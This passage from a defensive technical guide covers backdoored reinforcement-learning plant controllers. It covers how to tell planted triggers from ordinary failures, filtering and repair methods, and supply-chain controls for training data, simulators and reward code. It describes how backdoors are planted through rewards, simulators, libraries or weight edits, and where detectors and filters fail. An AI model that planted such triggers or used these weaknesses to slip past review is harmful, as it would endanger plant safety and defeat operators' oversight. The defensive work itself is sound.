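If the pump goes to 15 percent whatever it was doing before, the reviewer may suspect a backdoor's target action, but the cause could be ordinary. Unusual readings can push a network's output to the end of its range, though this can't explain a fixed speed in the middle of the range. The surrounding code may also substitute a default speed when a reading looks invalid, which the reviewer should be able to confirm or rule out by checking the code.

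Evidence from classifiers is mixed on whether a highly reliable trigger indicates a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe a test in which researchers searched traffic-sign classifiers for small patches that cause errors. In clean models, no patch of the same size and position as the planted triggers worked more than 80 percent of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. But Tao and colleagues found a patch in a clean model that worked 94 percent of the time, so high reliability is at most suggestive of a backdoor.

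### Dependence on an irrelevant reading

When a spare status bit causes a policy to slow a pump, the innocent explanation is usually a coincidence in the training data. For example, if maintenance always happened on quiet days, the policy could learn to slow the pump whenever the maintenance bit is on.

A model's error rate can even depend on something that isn't among its inputs. Reese and colleagues report another test, in which a clean model identified buildings in satellite images. Its error rate for military facilities between 8 and 9 in the morning differed markedly from its rate during the rest of the day, perhaps because of the light.

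This is the only one of the five signs for which researchers have built and tested a full diagnostic method. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) finds the internal features that a classifier normally uses to tell two classes apart, then checks whether a suspected trigger works through the same features. If so, it classes the trigger as natural. Adding this method to an existing detector removed 78 to 100 percent of false alarms, but the detector missed up to 30 percent more planted backdoors.

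For the pump, the reviewer could compare which readings lead the policy to slow it in the suspicious state and on ordinary days. If outdoor temperature is the main influence in both cases, the policy has probably applied a normal rule too broadly. Nobody has tested this comparison on controllers, and it would miss a backdoor whose trigger is built from relevant readings.

### Good coverage in training

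A lack of data is unlikely to explain the failure if the training set contains thousands of cold, heavily loaded hours in which the operators ran the pump fast. The reviewer should count those records and check which commands received the highest rewards. If low speeds did, the reward or the data is wrong, either by accident or deliberately.

Training on many examples doesn't guarantee that a policy learns the right behaviour, though. KataGo still had the flaw after its developer began up to a few tenths of a percent of its training games from ring positions. So did the program trained in the nine-round defence, where 18 percent of games were against an opponent that used rings.

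Thin coverage doesn't clear the controller either, because attackers also prefer rare states.

### An effect that serves someone

Investigators can find someone who benefited from almost any failure, so finding one is weak evidence of a backdoor on its own. This includes failures that look suspicious, such as one that lets a rival sell more power or one that damages the plant during a dispute with a contractor.

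Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could hide a base from this classifier by building a pitch, even though nobody had tampered with the model. No study has measured how often ordinary failures look deliberate.

A search for the largest loss of reward will find harmful states in both honest and backdoored controllers, so severe harm found this way is hardly evidence of intent. Severe harm is stronger evidence if the failure turned up in a random test and needs a condition that only one party can create.

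### Retrain with independent materials

The strongest test is to train new controllers and see whether they fail in the same way. This takes two groups of, say, ten controllers each, all with new random seeds. One group uses the vendor's data, simulator, reward code and software libraries. The other uses independent versions of all four and no pretrained parts from the vendor. In-house controllers from the acceptance tests can form the second group if they meet those conditions.

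| Vendor's materials | Independent materials | Most likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Failure recurs | No failure | Poisoning or an honest mistake in the vendor's materials |
| No failure | No failure | Someone edited the model after training, the original run was unlucky, or the vendor didn't use the materials it supplied |
| Failure recurs | Failure recurs | A flaw common to the training method or the available data, or a poisoned source that both groups share |
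| No failure | Failure recurs | A separate problem in the independent materials |

If the failure occurs only with the vendor's materials, the buyer can replace them one at a time. If replacing only the historian data makes the failure disappear, the cause could be a planted defect or an honest one, so the reviewer needs to compare the vendor's records of cold, heavily loaded hours with independent copies. Tao and colleagues used three image classifiers to build natural triggers, which exploit weaknesses nobody planted, and tried them on classifiers with different network designs trained on the same data. Most still worked more than 70 percent of the time.

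If both groups fail, the reviewer should look for anything they have in common. A shared training library, for example, could carry a backdoor like the one in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*. The groups may also share public data sets, weather files or physics packages.

A shared failure can also have an ordinary cause. The attack on KataGo worked on several other Go programs, including two closed-source ones, and on the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained only on its own games. For the cooling loop, the cause could be that neither data set contains enough cold days with a heavy load. If so, adding realistic examples of those conditions to the independent training should fix the failure.

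The reviewer should search the states near the suspicious one in every new controller, because replaying the exact readings can miss a flaw the controllers share. The original Go opponent won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer, but a version adapted to the transformer won 78 percent.

Retraining a few controllers can't rule out bad luck as the cause of a failure. If honest training produces the failure in one run out of ten, there is a 35 percent chance that it won't appear in any of ten new runs. The buyer would need 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

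### Estimating the probability

Suppose the buyer believes that one controller in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that the evidence is 50 times likelier with a backdoor than without one. Bayes' rule combines the two figures:

odds after the evidence = odds before × 50

Among 100,000 controllers, 100 would have a backdoor. If half of those and 1 percent of the other 99,900 showed the same signs, the buyer would see the signs in 50 backdoored controllers and 999 clean ones. Seeing the signs therefore raises the odds of a backdoor from 1:999 to 50:999, a probability of 4.8 percent.

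Findings about provenance (where the data, code and model came from) can change this figure a lot. Each row below adds one finding to the original evidence. The multipliers are guesses.

| Provenance finding | Multiplier | Probability of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 4.8% |
| Buyer's staff supervised the training, and independent data copies match | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Vendor can't explain where one month of data came from | 3 | 13% |
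| Delivered model differs from the one that left training, with no explanation | 10 | 33% |
| Someone rewrote commands in the cold-day records without authorisation | 200 | 91% |

The starting figures are also guesses. No case in a working plant is publicly known, so there is no record from which to calculate the 1 in 1,000. A starting probability of 1 in 100 would give 34 percent, and 1 in 10,000 would give 0.5 percent.

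Information about the strength of evidence is slightly better, though only for classifiers and similar models. Reese and colleagues report that in nine of TrojAI's first 12 rounds, 4 to 14 percent of the clean models were wrongly judged to be backdoored by at least half of the teams. Even if most teams had caught every backdoored model, a majority verdict of "backdoored" would have been at most 7 to 25 times as likely for a backdoored model as for a clean one, depending on the round. About half of the competition's models had backdoors, so a model with that verdict would have had at most an 88 to 96 percent chance of being backdoored. If only 1 in 1,000 models had a backdoor, the chance would be at most 0.7 to 2.4 percent.

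The five signs overlap, so multiplying a separate factor for each would count some evidence twice. For example, an output stuck at its maximum or minimum can produce both a sharp boundary and the same action from many starting points. It is safer for the buyer to judge the signs together and report a range.

### When the cause stays unknown

Whatever caused the failure, the controller shouldn't command the pump in that state until someone has fixed the problem or reliably limited its effects. The cause matters more for deciding what else to check, because a planted backdoor may have other triggers and may also be present in other controllers from the same source.

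A simple cost comparison can help with that wider decision. Suppose running the old conventional controller for three months during the investigation costs €20,000, and a triggered failure would cost €1 million. If a backdoor would certainly activate in that time, switching is worthwhile when the probability of a backdoor is above 2 percent. If it had only a one in four chance of activating, the threshold would be 8 percent. The estimate of 4.8 percent falls between the two, so the decision depends heavily on who could cause the trigger and how soon.

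The buyer should call a failure ordinary only after finding the specific mechanism behind it. Newly trained controllers should show the failure when the suspected cause is present but not when it has been corrected. The provenance records should also show how the mistake arose. Without that evidence, the report should record the cause as unknown, and the buyer should treat other controllers from the same source as suspect.

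### What to preserve

Once the plant is safe, investigators should copy whatever evidence would disappear soonest before anyone restarts, updates or retrains the controller, because these repairs can destroy it.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it may disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's working memory | Which earlier readings led to the command | Restart |
| Model file, surrounding code and settings | Whether the running version matches the accepted one | Vendor update |
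| Raw readings from sensors and local controllers | Whether someone falsified the readings | New data overwrites old |
| Login, network and maintenance records | Who had access, and when | Automatic deletion |
| Training data, reward code, simulator, libraries and random seeds | Whether the failure recurs in a repeat of the training | Vendor clears old projects |

The buyer should suspend the vendor's remote access before collecting these, because even an honest engineer might install a fix that overwrites the faulty version. Investigators should hash each file, store the original where nobody can alter it, and work on copies. They should also record who handled each item, because someone may later dispute whether it is genuine.

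Investigators should preserve evidence of an ordinary cause as carefully as evidence of a backdoor. Sensor calibration records, weather data and operators' notes may explain the failure. The sensor itself may also be evidence, so technicians shouldn't recalibrate or replace it until someone has recorded its error.

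## Removing or containing a suspected backdoor

A buyer who seriously suspects that a controller has a backdoor can withdraw it, filter its inputs, repair it, or train a replacement from trusted sources. Only withdrawal works against every possible trigger, and it requires another way to run the plant. Filters and repairs keep the controller in use, but each depends on an assumption about the trigger.

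### Filtering the readings

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy alone and clean its inputs, which they call sanitisation:

1. Run the suspect policy where no trigger can appear, and record the states.
2. Calculate from these states the directions in which the readings vary most.
3. Keep the strongest directions, which form the "safe subspace".
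4. In service, replace each observation with the nearest point in that subspace before the policy receives it.

Suppose the fictional cooling loop has only two readings, supply and return temperature, which average 25 and 31 °C. With a steady heat load and flow, they rise and fall together, so clean data lies on a line. Averaging the two deviations from normal gives the nearest point on the line. The true readings in the table are 26 and 32 °C.

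| What the intruder does | Readings received | Readings after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26, 32 | 26, 32 |
| Adds 2 to supply, subtracts 2 from return | 28, 30 | 26, 32 |
| Adds 2 to both | 28, 34 | 28, 34 |
| Adds 4 to supply only | 30, 32 | 28, 34 |

The filter completely removes the trigger that moves the readings at right angles to the line, but lets through the trigger that moves them along the line. When the intruder falsifies only the supply sensor, the filter turns an inconsistent pair of readings into a consistent but false pair.

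The filter also lets through a passive trigger that lies on the line, in which case the readings are true. It hides any real state that lies off the line. Suppose a heavier heat load raises the return water to 33 °C while the supply stays at 25 °C. The policy receives a supply reading of 26 °C and a return reading of 32 °C, which don't show that the water has exceeded its 32 °C limit. Alarms and interlocks should therefore always use the unfiltered readings.

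### What the guarantee covers

Bharti and colleagues proved that, with high probability,

V* − V(sanitised policy, with triggers) ≤ L / (1 − γ)² × √(sum of discarded variances) + ε

V* is the expected total discounted reward of the best policy without triggers. L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with its input. The discarded variances are the variances of clean data outside the safe subspace, and ε shrinks as the defender collects more clean samples. The proof assumes that the policy is optimal without the trigger, that its action probabilities have no sudden jumps as the input changes, and that the trigger is at right angles to the safe subspace.

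The bound is often too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, but the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. With sensor noise of 0.1 °C in the discarded direction, the bound is below 100 only if L is less than 0.1 per degree.

In tests on two Atari games, sanitised policies recovered their normal performance. The first game required at most 24 clean samples, and the second, whose input has 28,224 pixel values, required about 32,000. The trigger in the first game was an unused input that is always zero in normal play, so deleting that input would have worked as well.

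Bharti and colleagues kept every direction with a variance of at least 10⁻¹⁰. Unlike some pixels, a plant sensor never gives a perfectly constant reading, so this cut-off would remove no directions in a plant. The buyer would have to set it above the sensor noise.

*ORAN-DEFEND* tested sanitisation on recorded mobile-network data, which is the closest any test has come so far to infrastructure. The filter kept 20 directions from a state of 160 values. When the trigger lay outside the safe subspace, the filter restored all the reward lost to each of the four attacks tested.

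When the attacker instead altered the measurements in the ordinary way, the filter's effectiveness depended on how much of the change lay outside the subspace. The filter fully defeated the one attack where 98.5 percent of the change lay outside. For the other three attacks, where the share was 36 to 67 percent, it restored at most 22 percent of the lost reward. For the falsified supply sensor in the cooling loop, the share is 71 percent.

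An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce normal data, restored 94 to 100 percent against the same triggers. But the network controller had only two actions, one normal and one harmful, so a filter could score well by making every input look normal, even if it erased information that a pump controller would need.

*Recover Triggered States* (2023) describes a filter that relies on earlier states and actions instead. A learned model of the plant uses them to predict the next state, and the policy receives the prediction in place of a triggered state. If the supply reading jumped from 25 to 30 °C in a minute, the model would predict about 25 °C. The filter should be less effective against a slow or lasting trigger, because prediction errors accumulate. It would also fail to remove many passive triggers, because the model would predict them correctly.

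### Watching for unusual behaviour

Vyas and colleagues monitor activity inside the policy's network. They recorded 64 neurons during 10,000 clean episodes in a grid world with lava, and noted the range containing the middle 96 percent of each neuron's values. Their detector flags an episode when too many values fall outside these ranges. It flagged 92 percent of episodes with a trigger made of ordinary lava squares, and falsely flagged 3 percent of normal episodes.

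These results are for the best of many combinations of range and alarm threshold. A buyer who has never seen the trigger can't choose the settings that way. The detector also doesn't correct commands, so Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a fallback, such as a human operator.

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) uses only the readings and commands. It fits a statistical model to 20,000 clean episodes and flags steps where the model is unusually uncertain. The average AUC was about 0.86 across seven games and slightly higher when a separate piece of code contained the backdoor, whereas several defences that search for triggers did no better than chance. Against Q-Incept, the attack that rewrites recorded actions, the method caught 75 to 80 percent of triggered steps in two games and falsely flagged about 10 percent of normal ones. At one sample a minute, that would be about 144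 false alarms a day.

*BehaviorGuard* replaces suspicious commands. If the policy's action probabilities look unusual for five steps in a row, the method substitutes a reference action about half the time. The reference is the action taken most often at the same step in clean runs, regardless of the current state. Ignoring the current state would be dangerous in a plant, so the replacement there should come from a trusted controller that responds to current readings.

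### Finding the trigger and training against it

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) and *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) are methods for removing the backdoor from the policy itself. Both reconstruct a trigger, using abnormal rewards as a clue, and then fine-tune the policy to behave properly when the trigger appears.

For the pump, a trusted simulator would give the policy the false reading but calculate the reward from the true temperature. The policy would then learn that slowing the pump lowers its reward even when the trigger is present, which ordinary fine-tuning seldom teaches.

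The table shows results from *BehaviorGuard*, which tested its own competing method. It reports average scores for the first two games and the percentage of games won for the robot game. Plain retraining means further training without a reconstructed trigger.

| Defence | Breakout: no trigger / trigger | Space Invaders: no trigger / trigger | You Shall Not Pass: no trigger / trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
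| None | 445 / 33 | 722 / 114 | 49 / 18 |
| Plain retraining | 435 / 309 | 762 / 752 | 37 / 28 |
| Sanitisation | 212 / 221 | 282 / 429 | not tested |
| BIRD | 478 / 404 | 626 / 653 | 44 / 44 |
| SHINE | 506 / 571 | 880 / 952 | 48 / 47 |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 / 518 | 775 / 783 | 51 / 48 |

BIRD and SHINE did much better than plain retraining in Breakout and the robot game. In the two Atari games, SHINE's scores with the trigger present exceeded the original scores without it, so some of the gain probably came from the extra training.

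Sanitisation more than halved the normal scores in both Atari games, which did not happen in Bharti and colleagues' own tests. It may have had too little clean data, since *BehaviorGuard* used only ten episodes, or at most 20,000 states, for sanitisation in its timing test.

Later studies found that attackers can evade several of these defences. BIRD may also be impractical because, according to Guo and Huang, it needs the policy's value network, the part that estimates future reward during training. The plant doesn't need this network to run the controller, so a vendor may not deliver it.

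Reese and colleagues concluded after the TrojAI programme that completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is still unsolved, and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

### When the clean environment isn't clean

Most of these methods need an environment or data set that the defender knows is free of triggers. If the buyer has only the vendor's simulator and it contains an attack like Rathbun and colleagues' Daze, the supposedly clean runs will include triggers, and fine-tuning there could restore the backdoor.

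Sanitisation is especially vulnerable to triggered samples in its calibration data. With Bharti and colleagues' cut-off, a single triggered sample could make the filter treat the trigger's direction as safe. In *ORAN-DEFEND*, contaminating 10 percent of the calibration data reduced recovery against one attack from 99.9 percent to zero, although the defence could still remove triggers well outside the safe subspace. Vyas and colleagues' detector should tolerate a few triggered samples better, because its ranges exclude the most extreme 4 percent of values, but nobody has tested this.

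The filter needs only states, so the buyer could collect them from the real plant while a conventional controller runs it. Independent instruments should record the states across every season and operating mode. Even then, the data may contain a passive trigger. Repair by training also requires a safe way to try commands and see their results, which usually means a second simulator from an independent source.

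### What to do at a running plant

No published study has tested a complete response to a backdoored plant controller. The order of the steps below is based on engineering judgement, though there is evidence for some of them.

| Step | Evidence | Engineering judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a trusted controller | None from a backdoor incident at a plant | How to switch over, and to which controller |
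| Limit commands meanwhile | Simulated grid tests of a corrupted network behind hard limits | The limits for a particular plant |
| Retrain or repair | Repair tests in games | Which to choose |
| Repeat the search | Tests on games, simulated robots and a radio network | How much searching is enough |
| Return to service | None | All the conditions |

If the suspect policy has already slowed the pump, operators should bring it back to a safe speed by hand before switching to a trusted controller. If that is a PID controller, they also need to set its running sum of errors so that its output matches the current speed, or the pump may jump when the controller takes over. The trusted controller shouldn't share software with the suspect policy or use gains tuned from the same doubtful log.

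Limiting the policy's commands is a temporary measure for a plant that can't switch immediately, and a safeguard for later trials. At the heat load in the earlier example, the pump needs to run at 51 percent speed or more to keep the return water below 32 °C when the supply is at 25 °C, and at 72 percent or more when the supply is at 27 °C. A fixed minimum of 72 percent would cover both cases but use 73 percent more power than running at 60 percent. The limiter should run on separate hardware and also restrict how quickly the speed can change, to reduce wear.

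Repair methods such as BIRD need a clean environment, and a buyer with one can often use it to train a new policy instead. For a controller as small as the pump's, retraining is usually better because it doesn't depend on finding every trigger. Repair makes more sense for a large policy that would take weeks to train. If the buyer has no trusted environment, the conventional controller should stay in control.

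After the repair, the reviewer should search for triggers again, starting with the known trigger and states close to it, then covering the whole range. If the repair used triggers from one search method, the reviewer should use a different method or new starting points, since the retrained Go programs still lost to new opponents.

**Set conditions for return.** The plant's owner should write these down before seeing the new test results, and someone outside the project should approve them. Reasonable conditions are:

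- The investigation has found the cause, or the buyer has replaced everything from the suspect source.
- The new search finds no unexplained deviation, and it also finds most of the planted test backdoors.
- The controller passes its normal performance and safety tests.
- Operators have practised switching to the trusted controller, including in the state that caused the original failure.

The controller can then advise at first, without commanding the pump, and later command it within the temporary limits. The trial should include the conditions that caused the original failure, even if that means waiting for winter. If the controller issues an unexplained command outside the range of the in-house policies, the pump should go back to the conventional controller.

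## Protecting the training pipeline

An attacker may need to change only a few lines of a simulator to plant a backdoor, and a reviewer can run billions of tests without finding it. NIST cites a theoretical result that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from naturally occurring features of the data without making some assumption about the attack. Preventing tampering with training is therefore often easier than finding the damage afterwards.

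Most available controls protect integrity, meaning they can show that a file hasn't changed since a certain moment but not that it was sound then. Suppose someone rewrites data in the fictional cooling loop's historian in February and the buyer records a fingerprint of the data in March. Every later check will confirm that the tampered data is unchanged. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software while people write, build and deliver it, has the same limit. When a project adopts its rules for source code, "No claims are made for prior revisions." The controls should therefore start early, and the technical reviews have to establish that each item was sound when the controls began.

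### Listing what goes into training

The project starts with an inventory, which for the pump controller includes the simulator and its parameter files, the historian exports, the cleaning scripts, the reward code, the training libraries, any pretrained base model, and outside data such as weather files. Each entry gives the item's version, its supplier and the people who can change it. If the same person or firm is listed for the simulator, the reward code and the logs, they could plant a backdoor and hide the evidence alone.

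CISA and its partner agencies ask plant owners to keep an inventory of AI components and to request a software bill of materials from vendors. The bill of materials typically covers the components in the delivered product. The simulator and reward code usually aren't in the product, and neither is a poisoned training library like the one in TrojanentRL, so the buyer needs a second list of everything used in training.

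CISA also wants vendors to tell customers if they find signs that their AI can take inappropriate action. A utility with a good inventory can use such a warning to quickly work out which of its controllers share the affected part.

### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256 is a common hash function. Changing one temperature in two years of data produces a completely different SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

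Hashes don't help if the attacker can replace both the file and its recorded hash. A digital signature makes that harder. The signer uses a private key to calculate a code from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file in a release and puts one signature on the whole list. The files can include weights, settings and data sets. Editing any of them after signing makes the check fail.

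For data, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with agencies from the US and three other countries, recommends signing the original version and having each person who changes the data sign the new version. The changes go into a record that people can add to but not alter. One way to build such a record is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hash of entry n = H(change n, hash of entry n − 1)

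If an administrator rewrites January's entry, every hash since January changes. The administrator could recalculate them all, so somebody outside the historian team has to keep a recent hash. Emailing the latest hash to the plant's auditor every week would be enough. The NSA also advises checking the database's certificate before each training run and stopping the run if the check fails.

The plant's historian keeps adding data, so the plant can export and sign each month's raw data soon after the month ends. Any false readings in that data will also get a valid signature.

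Checking hashes also protects downloaded files. The NSA describes attackers buying expired web domains, sometimes for as little as $60, to replace data that public collections still link to. A weather file that the training software downloads for each run has the same weakness unless the software checks its hash.

### Isolated training runs

Each run should start from a clean, known installation, read only the inputs on the inventory and have no internet connection. The software then can't fetch a malicious package like torchtriton, and malware from an earlier run can't easily spread to the next.

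SLSA has three levels for the records that such a system produces.

| Build level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of who built the software, how and from what | Catches mistakes, but anyone can forge it |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Reveals changes made after the build |
| 3 | Runs can't influence one another, and code inside a run can't reach the signing key | Forgery requires a flaw that most attackers couldn't exploit |

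Level 3 suits training well because a training run executes a lot of other people's code. If a malicious simulator could read the signing key, it could forge the record of the run it was used in.

Even a level 3 record shows only which simulator and reward code were used, not how they were made, so a controller can reach level 3 with a simulator that has no level. SLSA (2025) announced work on separate rules for dependencies and for the build environment when it released version 1.2 in November 2025. In April 2026, SLSA's *Current activities* still listed both sets of rules as drafts.

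### Repeating a run exactly

The best check for edits made after training is to repeat the training and see whether it produces an identical policy, but training rarely repeats exactly. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In arithmetic with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total becomes 101. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. In reinforcement learning, a tiny difference can change one of the policy's commands, which changes the next state and everything the policy learns from it.

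The pump policy is small enough to train on a single processor core. With fixed random seeds and a simulator that adds no randomness, an exact repeat of the training run is realistic, though training this way is slower. For a larger policy, the training software can save its complete state every 10,000 steps. A second machine can restart from each save and compare its result with the next one, which leaves rounding differences little time to grow. A run of 2 million steps has 200 of these segments. If only one was altered, a random check of ten has a 5 percent chance of including it, so it is worth checking them all if there is enough computing time.

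The random numbers used in training also need protection. NIST cites an attack that manipulates them to make a classifier perform worse on chosen classes. The buyer should therefore pick the random seed after the vendor has handed over hashes of the code and data.

### Reviewing every change

SLSA's highest level for source code requires two trusted people to agree to each change, and any later edit needs a new review. The author can count as one of the two, so if the author is the attacker, only one honest person looks at the change. The reward code is short and rarely changes, so it is practical for a plant to require two reviewers besides the author. One should be a process engineer, because a programmer may not notice that a plausible-looking term rewards stopping the pump.

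Exceptions to review rules are a common weakness. SLSA gives the example of a project that exempts documentation, which lets an attacker submit a malicious program disguised as a help file. Simulator developers may be tempted to exempt parameter files, but changing one fault probability or trigger value can matter as much as adding new code. SLSA also lets organisations exempt trusted automated accounts. If a digital twin that recalibrates itself every night uses such an account, nobody reviews its changes to the simulated plant.

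Reviewers also need to understand what they are approving. SLSA requires a readable comparison for text files but only recommends one for other formats. A reviewer could not interpret a list of changed weights in a learned twin, so the software should show how the twin's predictions changed on a fixed set of plant states.

SLSA doesn't cover two people who collude, a harmful change that looks harmless, or a reviewer who approves without reading.

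### Who holds the data

The NSA recommends using training, development and evaluation data that don't overlap, in order to measure statistical bias properly. Separation also helps against an attacker, because someone who has seen the acceptance tests can choose a trigger that the tests don't contain. The plant should therefore give the test data to someone with no part in training, such as the operations manager, and keep the test scenarios and random seeds secret too.

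Plant data needs to be split into training and test sets by whole weeks. If the software assigns individual minutes at random, nearly identical readings taken a minute apart end up in both sets. The split also offers little protection if one historian administrator can rewrite both sets.

CISA prefers arrangements in which the plant sends data out and the AI supplier has no standing access to the plant network. A supplier that only receives a monthly export can't alter the plant's own copy of the data.

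### Buying or building a second simulator

CISA advises owners to validate and refine AI models in simulated environments before deployment, but the guidance doesn't cover how to check those environments. A policy backdoored by Daze, for example, would do very well in a test that used the same simulator.

The second simulator has to be independent of the first in practice. SLSA similarly warns that when several firms rebuild software to verify it, one flaw can compromise them all if they use the same tools. The inventory should show whether two cooling-loop simulators share a physics library or take their parameters from the same historian. Ideally, the second simulator would use the pump manufacturer's performance curve and a short supervised test at the plant.

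An engineer could probably write an adequate model of a cooling loop in a few weeks. A model of a distillation column would take much longer, and several owners of similar plants might share the cost.

### A record that lets someone retrain the controller

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) list what a training record should tie to the finished model:

- data versions and how the software sampled them
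- training code and configuration
- library versions
- training settings and random seeds
- the type of processor and its driver software
- start and end times, and hashes of the logs and output

The list doesn't name simulators or reward code separately, but a controller's record should include both, along with the fault and noise settings, the log of commands sent to the simulator, and the names of the people who approved each change. The best test of the record is whether someone outside the project can retrain the controller from it alone. The first attempt will probably show that something is missing.

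The record also helps after an incident. NIST describes "poison forensics", which traces a detected attack back to the training samples that caused it. Investigators can do this only if they still have those samples.

Vendors often refuse to disclose such details. SLSA acknowledges that giving outsiders the source code for an independent rebuild is unacceptable in many cases. As a compromise, the vendor can give the buyer hashes of the secret files at release and deposit the files with a third party. If investigators later open the deposit, they can use the hashes to check whether the vendor has changed anything. Short secrets, such as seeds, can be guessed from their hashes, because a computer can hash a million possible seeds in about a second and see which one matches. The vendor should therefore add a long random number to each short secret before hashing it, and deposit that number as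 well.

Signed files don't make every statement in the record trustworthy. Sharif notes in a draft internet standard with no official status that CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for describing a model's origins, provide no cryptographic verification. *Atlas* (2025) describes a prototype, tested on two training pipelines, that combines open-source tools to make the whole process more transparent.

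### What the official documents leave out

| Document | Main requests | Simulators and rewards |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, December 2025 | Component inventory, vendor transparency, control of plant data, staged tests | Recommends testing in simulators but not checking them; nothing on reward code |
| NSA, May 2025 | Signed data, a permanent record of changes, checks before each run | Nothing on either; mentions reinforcement learning only in passing |
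| NIST, March 2025 | Describes attacks and defences, including provenance records | Covers attacks through training code in general, and calls defending against them an open problem |
| SLSA 1.2, November 2025 | Reviewed source code, signed build records | Treats both as ordinary code, without judging what the code does |
| Maruseac and colleagues, June 2025 | One signature over all the files in a release | Could include both as files; details of training data are future work |

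The 2026 additions haven't closed these gaps. NIST's web page for the taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), lists only corrections. OpenSSF (2026), the foundation behind the signing format, included a talk on model provenance in the programme of an October 2026 event. The talk's abstract says AI models are still outside the established provenance frameworks and lists unverifiable training environments and unsigned models among the problems.

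A utility can therefore follow all five documents and still train in a simulator that nobody has examined. The simplest fix is to write "simulator" and "reward code" into the contract wherever the guidance uses the words "data" or "software".

### Continual retraining

Each retraining gives an attacker a new opportunity. NIST's three examples of real poisoning attacks, on a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all relied on models that kept learning after release. CISA recommends continually updating models with new plant data, while NSA wants verification each time new data enters the model. To follow both, a plant that retrains weekly would have to complete 52 rounds of checks a year, and it would probably skip most of them.

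It is safer to retrain once a year, or when performance has measurably declined. The plant can also hold new data for a month before using it, which gives operators time to report odd readings. The NSA suggests something similar for Wikipedia, where attackers could make false edits just before a scheduled snapshot.

Retraining from scratch on signed data is better than fine-tuning the previous policy, because fine-tuning can carry an old backdoor forward. Logs can also pass on a backdoor. Once a learned controller is in service, the historian records its commands. If a backdoor activates, the target action is logged too, and a policy trained by imitation could copy it.

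The NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual changes in a model's behaviour suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack. The rule is little use against a backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared yet.

### An insider with a valid key

If two people must sign each release, one dishonest employee can't issue a controller alone. Keeping the signing keys in hardware devices makes them harder to copy, and an outside copy of the signing log shows who used them.

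SLSA describes an administrator who switches off the review rule, submits a change and switches the rule back on. The person who runs the code repository therefore shouldn't also write the simulator or reward code, and someone else should be alerted whenever the repository's rules change.

These measures work within an organisation that the buyer broadly trusts. If the vendor is malicious and keeps its code closed, SLSA does not help, and the buyer has to rely on its own tests and materials.

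### One release of the pump controller

Suppose the factory trains version 4 of its pump policy in-house, from scratch, using a purchased simulator and two years of plant data. None of the documents above reports testing its controls against a backdoored control policy, so the table is based on how the attacks work.

| Artefact | Control | Attack stopped | Attack missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historian data | Signed monthly exports, with hashes held outside the team | Rewriting old rows, as CS-GBA would require | False readings or deliberately bad operation before signing |
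| Reward code | Two reviewers besides the author | An obvious bonus for stopping the pump | A well-disguised term; rewards altered after the code has run |
| Purchased simulator | Fixed version, with review of every parameter change | A tampered version swapped in after approval | Daze in the version the factory bought |
| Second simulator | Different authors, physics library and parameter source | Daze, if the factory replays the training runs | Tampering smaller than the normal disagreement between simulators |
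| Training libraries | Fixed versions from the original publishers, no internet | A malicious substitute package | Malicious code in the official version |
| Training run | Clean machine, with the signing key out of reach | Malware left by an earlier run; a forged record | Poison in an approved input |
| Test data | Held by the operations manager | A trigger chosen to avoid known tests | A trigger that the tests happen not to contain |
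| Controller file | Two signatures, checked whenever the file loads | Weight edits after signing, as in InfrectroRL | Edits before signing; two colluding signers |
| Release record | An outsider retrains from it | An undeclared edit between training and release | Poisoned inputs, which retraining reproduces |

Some of the controls compensate for weaknesses in others. For example, the outside retraining should catch an edit made before signing, and the second simulator addresses the attack that version control misses. The biggest remaining gap is plant data that was already false when the historian recorded it.

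### If a small utility can afford only a few

A small utility probably buys its controllers and may have only one or two control engineers. The ranking below is a judgement based on what each safeguard costs and which attacks it could stop.

1. Make the inventory, including who can change each item. It takes a few days, and without it the utility can't tell where the other controls are needed.
2. Keep hashed copies of the raw plant data and the accepted controller with someone outside the project, and check the controller's hash at every restart. This costs almost nothing, and nobody can go back and create an independent copy after the data has changed. The same person can keep some of the data aside for tests.
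3. Put the release record in the contract, with a third-party deposit for anything the vendor won't show. The utility has much less bargaining power once it has signed.
4. Have a process engineer from outside the vendor review the reward code and every change to it. Changing the reward is the most heavily studied way to plant a backdoor, and a reward like the pump's fits on one page. A neighbouring utility could supply the reviewer.
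5. Build a simple second simulator. It ranks fifth only because of its cost, since no other control on the list deals with a simulator that was malicious from the start.

Exactly repeatable training and a level 3 build system can wait, because they mostly protect clean inputs from tampering during the run, and the vendor is better placed to provide them. If the vendor also wrote the only simulator and the plant is as simple as a cooling loop, the second simulator should move up to third place.
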